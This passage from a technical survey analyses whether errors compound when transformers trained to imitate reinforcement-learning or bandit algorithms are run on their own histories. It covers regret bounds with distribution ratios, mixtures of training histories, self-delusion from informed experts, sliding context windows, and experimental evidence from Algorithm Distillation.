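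Since $g$ turns a history into action probabilities, it is itself an algorithm. Lin and colleagues prove that supervised pretraining imitates it. In Algorithm Distillation the teacher is $f$, so $g = f$. When the teacher supplies the best action, $g(a \mid H_t)$ is the probability that $a$ is the best action given the history. Drawing actions from these probabilities is Thompson sampling, or posterior sampling, a well-known way to explore.

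*Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot looking for an object that may be in place A, B or C. The teacher knows where the object is, so it never searches. Suppose the robot has searched A and found nothing. The object is at B in half of the training tasks that fit this history and at C in the other half, so half of the teacher's targets lead to B and half to C. The model learns to try one of the two at random. If it tries B and the object is not there either, every target leads to C. A model that imitates the teacher across many tasks therefore learns to search.

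This works only if the policy that generated the histories chose its actions without access to the hidden fact. If the teacher had generated them, its first step towards B would have revealed that fact.

In both designs, the right response $g$ to a history doesn't depend on the rule $f$ that produced it, as the definition of covariate shift requires. Wang and colleagues prove that the function that predicts best from each history also has the lowest expected loss under any rule for producing histories. So the mismatch wouldn't hurt a large enough model trained on unlimited data from an $f$ that gives every possible history some chance of occurring. The bounds are about finite data and imperfect models.

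### A bound with a distribution ratio

The ratio in the first section compared the model with $f$. Lin and colleagues put $g$ in the numerator instead and average over the histories that $g$ would produce on random tasks:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{H \sim g}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{g(a_t \mid H_t)}{f(a_t \mid H_t)}\right].$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is 1 if $f$ and $g$ always agree, and otherwise it is larger.

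Their theorem assumes $n$ independent training histories from $f$ and a model that gives the targets the highest likelihood within its class. The class may be infinite, so its size enters through a covering number $\mathcal{N}$, the smallest number of models such that every model in the class lies very close to one of them. Some model in the class must match $g$ up to an error $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, and each reward must lie between −1 and 1. Write $V$ for the expected total reward over $T$ steps. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

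$$\left|V(\text{model}) - V(g)\right| \le c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. To bound the learner's regret, add the regret of $g$.

The proof first considers histories that $f$ produced. On these histories, standard results on maximum likelihood bound the squared Hellinger distance between the model's action probabilities and those of $g$. Summed over the steps, this distance is at most of order $T\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)/n + T\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, a bound that does not yet involve the ratio.

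The next step moves from $f$'s histories to $g$'s. An average over $g$'s histories equals an average over $f$'s histories in which each history is weighted by the ratio of its probability under $g$ to its probability under $f$. The model's errors may be concentrated on the heavily weighted histories. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound even in that case, because the average of a product is at most the product of the factors' root mean squares. The mean square of the weights under $f$ equals their mean under $g$, which is $\mathcal{R}$, so the weights contribute a factor of $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$. Summing over the steps gives a total distance on $g$'s histories of at most order $T\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$ times the bracket in the theorem.

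To bound the difference in reward using the difference in actions, consider runs in which $g$ acts for the first $t$ steps and the model acts for the rest. Lowering $t$ from $T$ to 0 turns $g$'s run into the model's run. Each time $t$ drops by one, the model's action replaces one of $g$'s on a history that $g$ produced. This changes the run with probability at most the distance between their action distributions on that history. If the run changes, the total reward can change by an amount of order $T$, which gives the second factor of $T$.

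In the DAgger proof, the learner acts first and the expert finishes. Here the order is reversed, so after a disagreement the model continues without the expert, from a history it helped to write. This proof uses no information about what the model does from then on and assumes the worst case, much as Ross and Bagnell's does.

For Algorithm Distillation, every factor in the ratio is $f/f$, so $\mathcal{R} = 1$ and the bound has no penalty for mismatched histories. The $T^2$ factor remains, but here it seems to be an artifact of the proof, because the whole-run theorem also applies and gives a loss linear in $T$ for a fixed finite class that contains $f$. Lin and colleagues bound the error at each step separately, by a term of order $\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)/n$, whereas the whole-run argument bounds the error over the entire run by roughly the same amount.

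The bound is also far from tight in the amount of data it requires. Lin and colleagues show that a transformer can reproduce a slightly randomised form of LinUCB, a version of UCB for arms whose rewards depend linearly on known features. They also show that $\log\mathcal{N}$ for a suitable class of transformers grows no faster than about $T^{3.5}$. The second term of their regret bound is then of order $T^2\sqrt{T^{3.5}/n}$. Reducing it to $\sqrt{T}$, the order of LinUCB's own regret, requires $n$ to reach $T^{6.5}$, or about $10^{15}$ histories for 200 steps. They trained on 100,000 histories, and their transformer still came close to LinUCB.

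More data doesn't shrink the term with $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$. Over 200 steps with $\mathcal{R} = 1$, even $\varepsilon_{\text{real}} = 10^{-6}$ allows a loss of $200^2 \times \sqrt{10^{-6}} = 40$, before multiplying by the constant, out of a total reward of at most 200.

### When one rule writes the histories and another the targets

If $f$ pulls each of five arms with equal probability, any particular sequence of ten pulls has probability $5^{-10}$, about one in ten million. A training set of 100,000 histories has roughly a 1% chance of containing that sequence.

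If $g$ is a deterministic algorithm such as UCB, it follows a single sequence of pulls for any given rewards. The ratio is $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, and each further pull multiplies it by five. The theorem multiplies $1/\sqrt{n}$ by $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$, so getting the same bound as with histories produced by $g$ takes about 9.8 million times as many histories.

Thompson sampling randomises, which slows the ratio's growth early on. Each pull multiplies the ratio by $5\sum_a g(a \mid H_t)^2$ on average. Before there is any evidence, Thompson sampling picks every arm with equal probability, and the factor is 1. When it gives 90% to one arm and 2.5% to each of the others, the factor is 4.06, and ten such pulls multiply the ratio by about 1.2 million. The ratio grows fastest once $g$ concentrates on the best arm, even though its decisions are then easiest to imitate.

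Wang and colleagues point out that with best-action targets the ratio can be as large as $\exp(T)$. At that size the bound exceeds the total available reward, so it guarantees nothing. When $f$ is uniform and $g$ is near-deterministic, this usually happens within a few dozen pulls.

The ratio is large partly because it treats every ordering of the same pulls as a different history. In uniform data, a given ordering of six pulls of arm 2 and one of each other arm appears once in ten million histories, but there are 5,040 such orderings, and one of them appears about once in 1,900. In a bandit with fixed arms, only the counts and reward totals matter for deciding what to do next. For a class of models that use nothing else, the reweighting step could run over counts and totals, and the ratio would be much smaller. A transformer doesn't have this restriction built in. Lin and colleagues leave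 it to later research to find structure in the tasks that would avoid the pessimistic dependence on the ratio. Their transformer, trained only on uniform histories, kept up with Thompson sampling for about the first 30 pulls, by which point the ratio could in principle have been near $10^{21}$.

### Why a mixture caps the ratio

A small change to the training set removes the exponential. Let a share $\alpha$ of the training histories come from $g$, each one from beginning to end, and let the remainder come from a uniform rule $u$. The probability of any history in the mixture is

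$$P_{\text{mix}}(H) = \alpha P_g(H) + (1-\alpha)P_u(H) \ge \alpha P_g(H).$$

Dividing gives $P_g(H)/P_{\text{mix}}(H) \le 1/\alpha$. This holds for every history, so it also holds for the average, and $\mathcal{R} \le 1/\alpha$ for runs of any length. The bound worsens by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$ if half of the histories come from $g$, and at most about 3.2 if a tenth do.

The cap on the ratio depends on mixing complete histories. Suppose a coin toss before each pull instead decides whether $g$ or the uniform rule chooses the arm. With five arms and a $g$ that never randomises, the mixed rule takes $g$'s action with probability $0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6$, so the ratio grows by a factor of 1/0.6 with each pull.

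| Training histories | $\mathcal{R}$ after 10 pulls | $\mathcal{R}$ after 200 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| All from the uniform rule | 9.8 million | about $10^{140}$ |
| Coin toss before each pull | 165 | about $10^{44}$ |
| Half of the histories from $g$, half from the uniform rule | 2 | 2 |
| All from $g$ | 1 | 1 |

Both mixed data sets contain $g$'s actions about equally often, but only the one with complete histories contains many long uninterrupted runs, which are the inputs a good imitation of $g$ will receive.

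This guarantee requires running $g$. With best-action targets, $g$ is posterior sampling, which requires the probability of every possible task given the history. Computing this is simple for a bandit with rewards of 0 and 1 but usually infeasible for a robot. Lin and colleagues suggest adding histories from algorithms that resemble $g$, but this weakens the guarantee. For a substitute $g'$, the cap becomes $1/\alpha$ times the ratio between $g$ and $g'$, which is again a product over steps. After 200 pulls, that ratio reaches about 7 if it grows by 1% per pull and about 17,000 if it grows by 5%.

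### Distances between distributions of histories

The model in training is one possible substitute for $g$, and it gets better as training goes on. Wang and colleagues analyse a training set in which a share $\kappa$ of the histories comes from $f$ and the remainder from an earlier version of the model, written $\text{model}_0$ here. Let $\hat{L}$ be the training loss and $L$ the loss on histories that the final model produces. Their Proposition 3.2 gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

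$$L \le \hat{L} + \sqrt{\frac{\text{Comp}}{nT}} + O\!\left(\kappa T\, W(f, \text{model}) + (1-\kappa)\,T\, W(\text{model}_0, \text{model}) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{nT}}\right).$$

Comp measures how flexible the model class is. $W(f, \text{model})$ is the average over tasks of the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distributions of histories and targets that arise when $f$ acts and when the model acts. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

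The proposition assumes that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz, so changing a history by some amount changes the loss by at most $D$ times that amount. A standard concentration argument first shows that $\hat{L}$ is close to the expected loss on the mixed training histories. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their averages of any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The expected loss under $f$'s histories therefore differs from that under the model's own by at most $TD$ times $W(f, \text{model})$. The same holds for $\text{model}_0$. Weighting the two inequalities by $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$ and adding them gives the result.

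With $\kappa = 1$, the whole penalty depends on how far the model's histories are from $f$'s. With $\kappa = 0$ and an earlier version close to the final one, the penalty is small, but producing histories by running the model takes more computation.

For a bandit, a low $L$ also means low regret. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the best arm, its expected regret on that pull is at most $\Delta(1-p)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and the worst arm. Since $1-p \le -\log p$, and $-\log p$ is the model's prediction loss, the regret over the run is at most $\Delta L$.

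A distance has an advantage over a ratio when the network can take an action that $f$ never takes. The network in the earlier example pulls arm 1 twice at the start in one run out of a hundred. UCB never does this, so the ratio of such a history's probability under the network to its probability under UCB has no finite value. If the other 99 runs match UCB's, the Wasserstein distance is at most a hundredth of the largest distance between two histories.

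The bound permits a large gap when $D$ is large, even if the distance is small. A network has a large $D$ if its choice flips when one entry of its history changes. Wang and colleagues warn that $D$ may be very large for a transformer, and they offer the bound to illustrate how the quantities relate, without claiming that it predicts test error. A small $D$ does not imply a low loss, because a network that ignores its history has the same loss on all histories, and that loss can be high.

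The distance $W(f, \text{model})$ also depends on the trained model, so nobody can compute it before training, and the proposition doesn't limit how fast it grows with $T$. The factors of $T$ also need some caution because, as printed, the deployment loss is a sum over the steps while the training loss is an average, and the $\sqrt{nT}$ terms treat the steps of one history as independent observations. Neither problem affects the role of $\kappa$, which is the useful part.

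### Errors counted by the episode

Poddar and colleagues train a model on histories it generated, with targets from a privileged expert, and their appendix compares this with training on a fixed set of histories. They count errors per episode. The hidden fact $z$, such as the location of the goal, stays fixed for $K$ episodes. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a guess about $z$ and acts as the expert would if the guess were right. Posterior sampling, $g$, draws this guess from the probability distribution of $z$ given the history.

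The error in episode $k$ is

$$e_k = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(\text{model}(\cdot \mid h),\, g(\cdot \mid h)\big)\right],$$

where $h$ contains the $k-1$ episodes that the learner has already played. The total variation distance TV runs from 0 to 1. It equals the smallest probability with which two draws, one from each distribution, can be made to differ. Each episode earns between 0 and 1, and Poddar and colleagues assume that the learner's total shortfall against posterior sampling is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_K$.

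Suppose first that a learner trained on a fixed set of histories produced by posterior sampling, and that its error on those histories is at most $\varepsilon$ in every episode. The coupling argument behind the classic quadratic bound then applies, with episodes in place of steps. The learner and posterior sampling run side by side, with their random draws linked so that their guesses differ as rarely as possible. By the start of episode $k$, the two histories differ with probability at most $(k-1)\varepsilon$, and in that case the learner's error could be as high as 1. Adding the $\varepsilon$ that applies while they agree gives $e_k \le k\varepsilon$. The total over $K$ episodes is therefore at most $\varepsilon K(K+1)/2$, which is of order $\varepsilon K^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 40 episodes, the bound is 8.2 episodes' worth of reward.

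Suppose the learner trains in rounds, as in DAgger, and the current model generates each round's histories. Let $\varepsilon_K$ be the lowest average error that any single model in the class could achieve on the histories from all rounds, and assume that the successive models' errors, each measured on the model's own histories, average at most $\varepsilon_K + \gamma_K$. At least one model does no worse than this average, so its errors over $K$ episodes add up to at most $K(\varepsilon_K + \gamma_K)$, which is linear in $K$. If $\varepsilon_K + \gamma_K = 0.01$, the bound over 40 episodes is 0.4. Training on $N$ histories per round adds a term of order $K/\sqrt{N}$ to the bound, ignoring logarithms.

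As with DAgger, the convexity argument for a shrinking $\gamma_K$ doesn't cover transformers. The two upper bounds aren't directly comparable because their error rates refer to different histories. The fixed training set here contains only competent play, while the histories from all rounds include those of weak early models, so $\varepsilon_K$ may well be larger than $\varepsilon$.

Poddar and colleagues state their assumption about the shortfall for each episode separately, and in that form it can fail, because a wasted episode also deprives the learner of information. If the robot with three places to search can search one per episode, posterior sampling succeeds with probability 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second and 1 from the third onwards. A learner that repeats a failed search in the second episode and otherwise acts correctly succeeds with probabilities 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and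 then 1. It loses 1/3 in the second episode and another 1/3 in the third, where it made no error, so the assumption fails there. The assumption still holds for the total over all episodes. The second episode's error is 2/3, the probability that the first search failed, and the total shortfall is also 2/3, because the mistake only delays the search by one episode. An agent whose context window drops old episodes, or whose mistakes permanently alter the environment, could lose more.

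Their treatment of other training histories is less convincing. They are right that the mismatch is "only larger" for random histories, but a larger mismatch weakens the bound without making the learner worse. Random histories are full of repeated searches and wasted moves, so a model trained on them has seen what to do after a mistake, whereas one trained on posterior sampling rarely has.

### Upper bounds and actual drift

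All three results are upper bounds, and none has a matching lower bound for a trained transformer. The quadratic bound for fixed training sets applies both to a learner that never recovers from a wrong guess and to one that recovers in the next episode, and these two learners can have the same error on the training histories.

The quadratic and linear rates therefore describe the worst learner that fits the assumptions. Showing that drift happens would take either a proof that ordinary training on some specified histories produces a learner that doesn't recover, or an experiment that measures how often trained models err after making a mistake.

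## When can a learner recover from its own mistakes?

An in-context learner that pulls the wrong arm in a bandit task still gets a real reward from that arm. The reward gives the same information about the task whether UCB, a random rule or a mistake led to the pull. If the task allows recovery, a learner that draws the right conclusions from its history can therefore use one mistake to avoid the next, and its errors needn't accumulate.

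### A wrong pull is still evidence

Take a bandit with two arms and two possible environments, equally likely beforehand. Arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5 in both. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.8 in the good environment and 0.2 in the bad one. Suppose that a rule $f$, which doesn't know the environment, pulls arm A with probability $f(A)$, and the arm pays. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the good environment rises to

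$$\frac{0.5 \cdot f(A) \cdot 0.8}{0.5 \cdot f(A) \cdot 0.8 + 0.5 \cdot f(A) \cdot 0.2} = 0.8.$$

The factor $f(A)$ cancels because the rule was equally likely to pull A in both environments, so the probability of the good environment is 0.8 no matter who chose the arm. Each further win multiplies the odds of the good environment by four, and each loss divides them by four. In the bad environment, losses are four times as common as wins, so a learner misled by a lucky first pull usually needs only a few more pulls of A to correct its mistake.

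The same cancellation explains why, in Proposition 4.1 of Wang and colleagues, a single function predicts best whichever rule $f$ generated the histories. Call it $\mathrm{Alg}^*$. For every history $H$, it gives the response with the lowest expected loss against the best action $a^*$, averaged over the environments that could have produced $H$. Group the loss by history:

$$L_f(\mathrm{Alg}) = \sum_t \sum_H P_f(H_t = H)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\mathrm{Alg}(H), a^*) \mid H\right].$$

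The rule $f$ affects only the weights $P_f$, because it drops out of the expectation for the same reason that $f(A)$ cancelled above. $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ makes every expectation as small as possible, so it minimises the weighted sum whatever the weights are. If $f$ is the model itself, the sum is the deployment loss, so $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ minimises that too.

The proposition needs targets that don't depend on which policy acted. The best action meets this condition, but a substitute for it may not. When the best action is unknown, a teacher can estimate it from the complete recorded history, a variant that Lin and colleagues also analyse. If $f$ rarely pulled arm A, the history contains little evidence for A, and the teacher will seldom recommend it. The learned response then generally depends on $f$. Lin and colleagues recover a guarantee only by assuming that the teacher's estimates are close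 to posterior sampling.

### Histories that the training data lack

If $f$ never produces a history, that history has zero weight in the training loss, so the loss is the same however the learner responds to it. This happened in the three-armed bandit, where UCB's records never began with the same arm twice, and two networks with equal training loss responded differently to histories that did. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) makes the same argument about dialogue systems trained on recorded conversations. Users will object or sound confused when they meet an error, and an agent that never trained on such exchanges lacks the skills to recover.

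Small weights cause a milder form of the problem. If a history appears in one training record out of 100,000, a bad response to it adds 1/100,000 of its loss to the training average. If the deployed learner reaches that history in one run out of 100, the same response has 1,000 times as much weight in the learner's average loss. Proposition 4.1 compares all possible functions and assumes unlimited data. But a network of limited size has to be wrong somewhere, and training pushes its errors towards the histories that $f$ seldom produces.

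Training on random histories helps a learner recover from its own mistakes. For their five-armed bandits, Lee and colleagues mixed random pulling frequencies with extra weight on one randomly chosen arm. Some of their records therefore consist mostly of pulls of a poor arm, much like the history of a learner stuck on one, but the target is still the best arm. A good source algorithm would rarely produce such a record. Run and Ding describe the choice of histories as a tradeoff in Algorithm Distillation, because histories from a strong learner give clean examples of improvement, while noisier ones may be closer to deployment but can make the targets ambiguous. Training on mistakes can also work in more complicated settings. The language-model agents in *PivotOPD* (2026) learned to recover from replayed errors without access to the teacher's hidden information.

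### When the actions are evidence too

$f(A)$ does not cancel if the rule for choosing the arm used knowledge of the environment. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens it, so a prize follows every choice in the expert's records. A model trained to predict these records has no information about the prize's location and picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

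The same mistake can keep a learner on a bad arm. Suppose the training records come from an expert that knows the environment and pulls the better arm 90% of the time. In those records, a pull of A is evidence that A is the better arm, with odds of nine to one. A model that predicts the expert's next action as accurately as possible has to use that evidence, and it will also treat its own pulls of A as evidence that A is better.

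| Pulls of arm A so far | Probability of the good environment, from rewards alone | Probability if an informed expert had chosen the pulls |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| One loss | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Three losses | 0.02 | 0.92 |

In the last column, each losing pull of A raises the model's probability that the environment is good, because the choice of A is stronger evidence than the loss. After three losses in a row, the model pulls A again with probability 0.84. It drifts even though it predicts the expert perfectly.

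A learner can mistake its own actions for evidence about which task it faces, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. Their correction removes the factor for the learner's actions from Bayes' rule and keeps the factor for the results, since "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". Ordinary supervised training cannot make this correction. The correction is unnecessary when the training targets are the best actions and the histories come from a rule that didn't know the task. The problem also shrinks when the observations reveal which task it is.

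Algorithm Distillation falls in between. Its source algorithm learns about the task only through its history, so its actions contain no information about the rewards that the history lacks. But the model is trained to predict the source's next action, which also depends on things the history doesn't show, such as the weights of the A3C network in Dark Room or how far the source is through an exploration schedule. The model has to infer these from the source's past behavior.

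Suppose the source makes a pointless move 40% of the time early in its training and 4% of the time late. One pointless move in the context multiplies the odds that the source is still a beginner by ten, and it takes about five sensible moves to cancel that. This inference is sound for histories the source generated. But if the model made the pointless move by mistake, it then acts more like a beginner, even though the task hasn't changed and even if the history already shows where the goal is.

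This doesn't harm a perfect copy, which samples every action with the right probability and so produces the same mixture of histories as the source, including the occasional clumsy stretch. An imperfect copy adds its own mistakes. With the numbers above, a history in which more than about 17% of the moves are pointless looks more like a beginner's than an expert's, and a model that reaches this level is likely to stay there for a while. A history from a different author misleads the model in the same way. Given a long record of random moves, it should continue as the source would at its most random stage, however informative the rewards are.

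A learner doesn't need to infer the hidden state if its input includes it. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) studies a transformer that imitates SARSA, an algorithm that uses a set of weights to estimate the long-run reward of each action and adjusts them after each batch of experience. The prompt contains the current weights and a short window of recent steps. The transformer outputs the adjusted weights, which then determine how the agent acts. Older steps can be dropped because the weights summarise them. On unseen tasks, the trained model closely followed SARSA, though the tasks were small and the model had a single simplified attention layer. The adjusted weights go into the next prompt, so any error in them still carries over.

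### Perfect prediction without learning

$\mathrm{Alg}^*$ can perform badly even when nothing misleads it. What it does depends on the loss. With the logarithmic loss and a fixed list of actions, it amounts to posterior sampling. Continuous actions, such as prices, often call for the squared loss, and $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ then returns the *average* of the possible best actions. (With the absolute loss it returns their median.)

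In Proposition 4.3, Wang and colleagues construct cases where averaging fails in every environment. In one, a seller sets a price $p$ and observes demand with random noise. The expected demand is either $2 - p$, where the best price is 1, or $0.8 - 0.2p$, where the best price is 2. Both are equally likely, so $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ starts at the average of the two best prices, 1.5. At that price the expected demand is 0.5 in both environments, so the seller can't learn from sales which one is real. The probabilities stay at one half and the price stays at 1.5. The seller loses 0.25 per step in the first environment and 0.05 in the second, so the regret is linear in $T$.

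This learner makes the best possible prediction for every history it sees, and more training data wouldn't help. It fails because the prices it sets never produce the evidence it would need to correct them. Its loss also grows at a constant rate, whereas the loss from compounding error accelerates.

(The other construction is a linear bandit, and as printed it has a flaw. Its actions are points in a square, and one corner of the square is the best action in both environments, so the result depends on which of several equally good actions the teacher names. Replacing the square by a disc removes the tie and leaves the argument intact.)

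A learner can avoid the trap by sampling its actions. If a seller offers prices of 1 and 2 equally often, expected demand at either price differs by 0.4 between the environments, so evidence soon builds up. A learner that always takes its most probable action loses this benefit. In the two-armed bandit, if the good environment has a prior probability of 0.4, arm B is most likely to be best, so the learner always pulls B and learns nothing about A. In the good environment, it loses 0.3 on every pull. Lee and colleagues sample actions when their model explores a new task, and take the most probable action only when the model is given a fixed set of records.

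### How errors can help

Wang and colleagues never saw linear regret in their experiments, even with the squared loss. Their Proposition 4.4 offers an explanation: a trained network is $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ plus some error, and the error supplies the missing exploration. Suppose there are $k$ equally likely environments. Let $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ be the most that the network's errors cost in expected reward per step, compared with $\mathrm{Alg}^*$. Let $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ be the least information that a step provides for telling the true environment from any other, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes they predict. Under some further conditions on the noise and the rewards, and ignoring logarithms of $T$,

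$$\text{Regret} \le O\left(\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\,T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}\right).$$

In the proof, the log odds of the true environment rise by at least $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ per step on average. A concentration inequality shows that after on the order of $\log(kT^2)/\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ steps, the probability of each wrong environment shrinks exponentially. Until then the learner may lose a constant amount per step, which gives the second term. The first term is the loss from the errors themselves, which continue for the whole run.

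The pricing example shows how the two terms trade off. If the network's price randomly lands 0.1 above or below the intended price, each sale around a price of 1.5 provides 0.0032 units of information, and $\log k/\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ is about 220 steps. The errors lose at most 0.01 per step, compared with the 0.25 that the error-free seller can lose. With errors of 0.3, the learning term falls to about 24 steps and the loss from errors rises to 0.09 per step. Regret is still linear in $T$ in both cases, but with a much smaller slope.

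The errors have to be useful. A network that always sets its price at exactly 1.5 fully satisfies the first condition but violates the second. Wang and colleagues show that both conditions can hold, using a linear bandit in which random errors average out and don't reduce the average reward. The errors can't average out throughout a run if the best action lies at the edge of the permitted set, because errors in one direction would then put the action outside the set.

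The measurements roughly fit this explanation. The trained model's actions were close to those of $\mathrm{Alg}^*$, though the differences grew with problem complexity. On a linear bandit with four possible environments, the transformer reached the best action sooner than posterior averaging did. On a 20-armed bandit, it had lower regret than posterior sampling, which explored too much in the early steps. These runs lasted only 100 steps, too short to rule out a small linear term in the regret. They are also weak evidence about a model trained only on another algorithm's records, because the training procedure included histories generated by the model itself.

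### What a sliding window forgets

So far the learner has had its complete history. With a context window of $W$ steps, it loses both its mistakes and useful evidence after $W$ steps. In the bad environment of the two-armed bandit, a learner with a 50-pull window may pull A a few times, lose, and settle on B. Once those losses have left the window, its probability for the good environment returns to 0.5 and it tries A again. This cycle repeats for as long as the run lasts, so the learner's regret grows in proportion to $T$, though slowly.

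That describes a model trained on histories from a random rule. If the histories came from an adaptive algorithm such as UCB, and a window cuts off the earlier rewards, a pull becomes evidence about the environment again, as in the informed expert's records. This is because UCB's choices depend on all the rewards so far, including those outside the window.

Continuing the pattern in its recent history can be useful to a model. If the last 50 pulls were all of arm B, the source had probably found A to be worse, and a model that continues with B keeps that conclusion after losing the evidence for it. But this also preserves errors. Suppose the source is UCB, the best arm has a mean reward of 0.8 and another has 0.2. After 1,000 pulls, UCB goes more than 100 pulls between tries of the worse arm, so 50-pull windows without it are common in the training records. A model that neglects an arm because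 of an early mistake produces the same kind of window. Because it was trained on UCB's records, it will tend to treat the arm as one that the source had already rejected, and it will keep neglecting the arm long after the mistake has left the window.

A sliding window hurts performance less when the task keeps providing new evidence. Wang and colleagues trained a transformer with a sliding window on runs of 100 steps and then ran it for 200 on the newsvendor problem, in which a shop repeatedly decides how much stock to order and pays for both leftovers and missed sales. Its orders stayed close to optimal after step 100, and its regret was lower than that of the hand-designed methods, even when the shop could observe only the demand its stock could meet. Each order brings new information about the same demand curve, so recent steps can replace those that have left the window. In a bandit problem,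 by contrast, the learner gets no new information about an arm it has stopped pulling.

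## Do errors compound when in-context learners are run?

A learner that neglects a good arm because of an early mistake may recover when the next reward arrives, or it may keep neglecting the arm. Both outcomes are theoretically possible for a trained model, so experiments are needed to find out which occurs. The available experiments differ in how directly they measure drift.

### Two losses at every step

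The most direct test compares the model's predictions on the source algorithm's histories with its predictions on its own. A researcher draws new tasks from the training distribution and runs both the source algorithm $f$ and the model on each. At each step $t$, the researcher computes the model's average prediction loss on the source's histories, $\ell_f(t)$, and on the model's own, $\ell_{\text{model}}(t)$. These are the losses $L_f$ and $L$ from the first section, computed separately at each step.

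At step 1 the two losses are equal, because neither history contains an action yet. If the gap stays near zero afterwards, the model does about as well on its own histories as on the others. If the gap opens early and then stays level, the model does worse on its own histories, but its errors don't compound. A gap that keeps widening indicates compounding error. Bengio and colleagues made a similar comparison for speech recognition, but averaged over all positions.

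The test needs a correct next action for every history the model might produce. When the targets are best actions, the simulator supplies it. UCB also gives one for any history, because its formula needs only counts and averages. A3C, the source algorithm in Dark Room, doesn't give one for a history the transformer produced, because its next action depends on network weights trained on the experience of 100 parallel actors, and no such weights exist for that history.

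Loss can also be higher on self-generated histories without any error by the model. In the two-armed bandit of the previous section, arm B's reward probability is always 0.5, and arm A's is either 0.8 or 0.2. If a history contains only pulls of B, even the ideal predictor can't tell which arm is best, and its logarithmic loss is 0.69. Its loss is 0.50 after one pull of A and averages 0.37 after two. A learner that seldom tries A therefore has a higher loss on its own histories than on those collected by a uniform rule, even if its predictions are ideal. To isolate the model's own errors, a researcher has to subtract the ideal predictor's loss at each position, which is easy to compute for a small bandit but rarely possible for a robot.

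### What regret and return leave open

Regret is easier to measure, since it requires only the rewards and the value of the best action. The useful quantity is how regret changes with run length. The table gives the expected loss for three made-up learners that each lose at most 1 per step.

| Learner | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning, regret $5\ln T$ | 23 | 26 | 30 | 33 |
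| Loses 0.3 on every step | 30 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| Slips with probability 0.01 per step and never recovers | 37 | 114 | 303 | 701 |

The third learner's loss triples between 100 and 200 steps, which distinguishes it from the second learner. Between 400 and 800 steps its loss grows only 2.3-fold, because nearly every run has already failed. Compounding is therefore easiest to see in short runs. The spread between runs also matters as much as the mean, because the same average loss can come from a small loss in every run or a total loss in a few.

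Lin and colleagues noticed in early experiments that their transformers generalised poorly to runs longer than those seen in training. A model trained on 200-step histories that fails at step 300 may never have learned what to do at step 300, whether or not it generated the history itself.

A falling return is even weaker evidence of compounding error, because the source algorithm's returns may fall too. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) considered this when choosing source algorithms for *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*. Two candidates, SAC and DroQ, learn from little data, but in some tasks their performance fluctuates sharply during training. Beaussant and Mounsif warn that a model imitating them might show the same volatility, as a perfect copy would.

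A return that is low throughout can likewise come from the training records. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* that ordinary next-action training on records of weak policies amounts to imitating them, and so produces weak performance. To address this, they give more training weight to actions that a learned value estimate rates as better than the policy's average. Attributing low returns to self-generated histories therefore requires comparing the model with the policies that produced its training records, and preferably also with the best policy that could be computed from the same history.

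### Long runs that stay on course

The longest runs come from Algorithm Distillation. In the main experiments, Laskin and colleagues had the model fill its own context from the start. They trained five models and tested each on 20 sampled tasks, for 100 runs per environment. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes in the Dark environments (20,000 steps in Dark Room) and 160 episodes in Watermaze, a maze with a hidden platform where the agent observes only images.

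The Algorithm Distillation model improved in every environment. Laskin and colleagues used RL² as an approximate ceiling and gave it a billion steps of interaction. RL² trains a network with memory on its own experience in many tasks. By the end, the Algorithm Distillation model matched RL² in the Dark environments and came within 13% of it in Watermaze. One Dark environment has an invisible key and an invisible door, which makes 6,561 possible tasks. The model saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training but still came close to the best possible return.

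These runs rule out the theory's worst case for these tasks. A learner that made one fatal mistake per 1,000 steps on average would get through 20,000 steps without making one in about two runs out of a billion. Laskin and colleagues also found that a context of two to four episodes was enough for near-optimal learning. With a window of four episodes, the model replaces its entire context 250 times in 1,000 episodes, so after the beginning its context contains only its own behaviour, produced in response to its own earlier behaviour.

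The averages don't rule out milder drift. The source algorithm finished slightly higher than the model, and a return curve can't show whether the difference comes from the model acting on its own histories or from ordinary prediction error. A mean over 100 runs would also change little if two or three of them failed.

Results on bandits are similar over shorter runs. Lin and colleagues trained a transformer on records of LinUCB playing a bandit with noisy rewards and ten arms, each described by five numbers. In 500 simulated runs of 200 pulls each, the transformer's regret was comparable to LinUCB's and lower than Thompson sampling's. Lin and colleagues suspect that the small remaining gap comes from the network's limited size.

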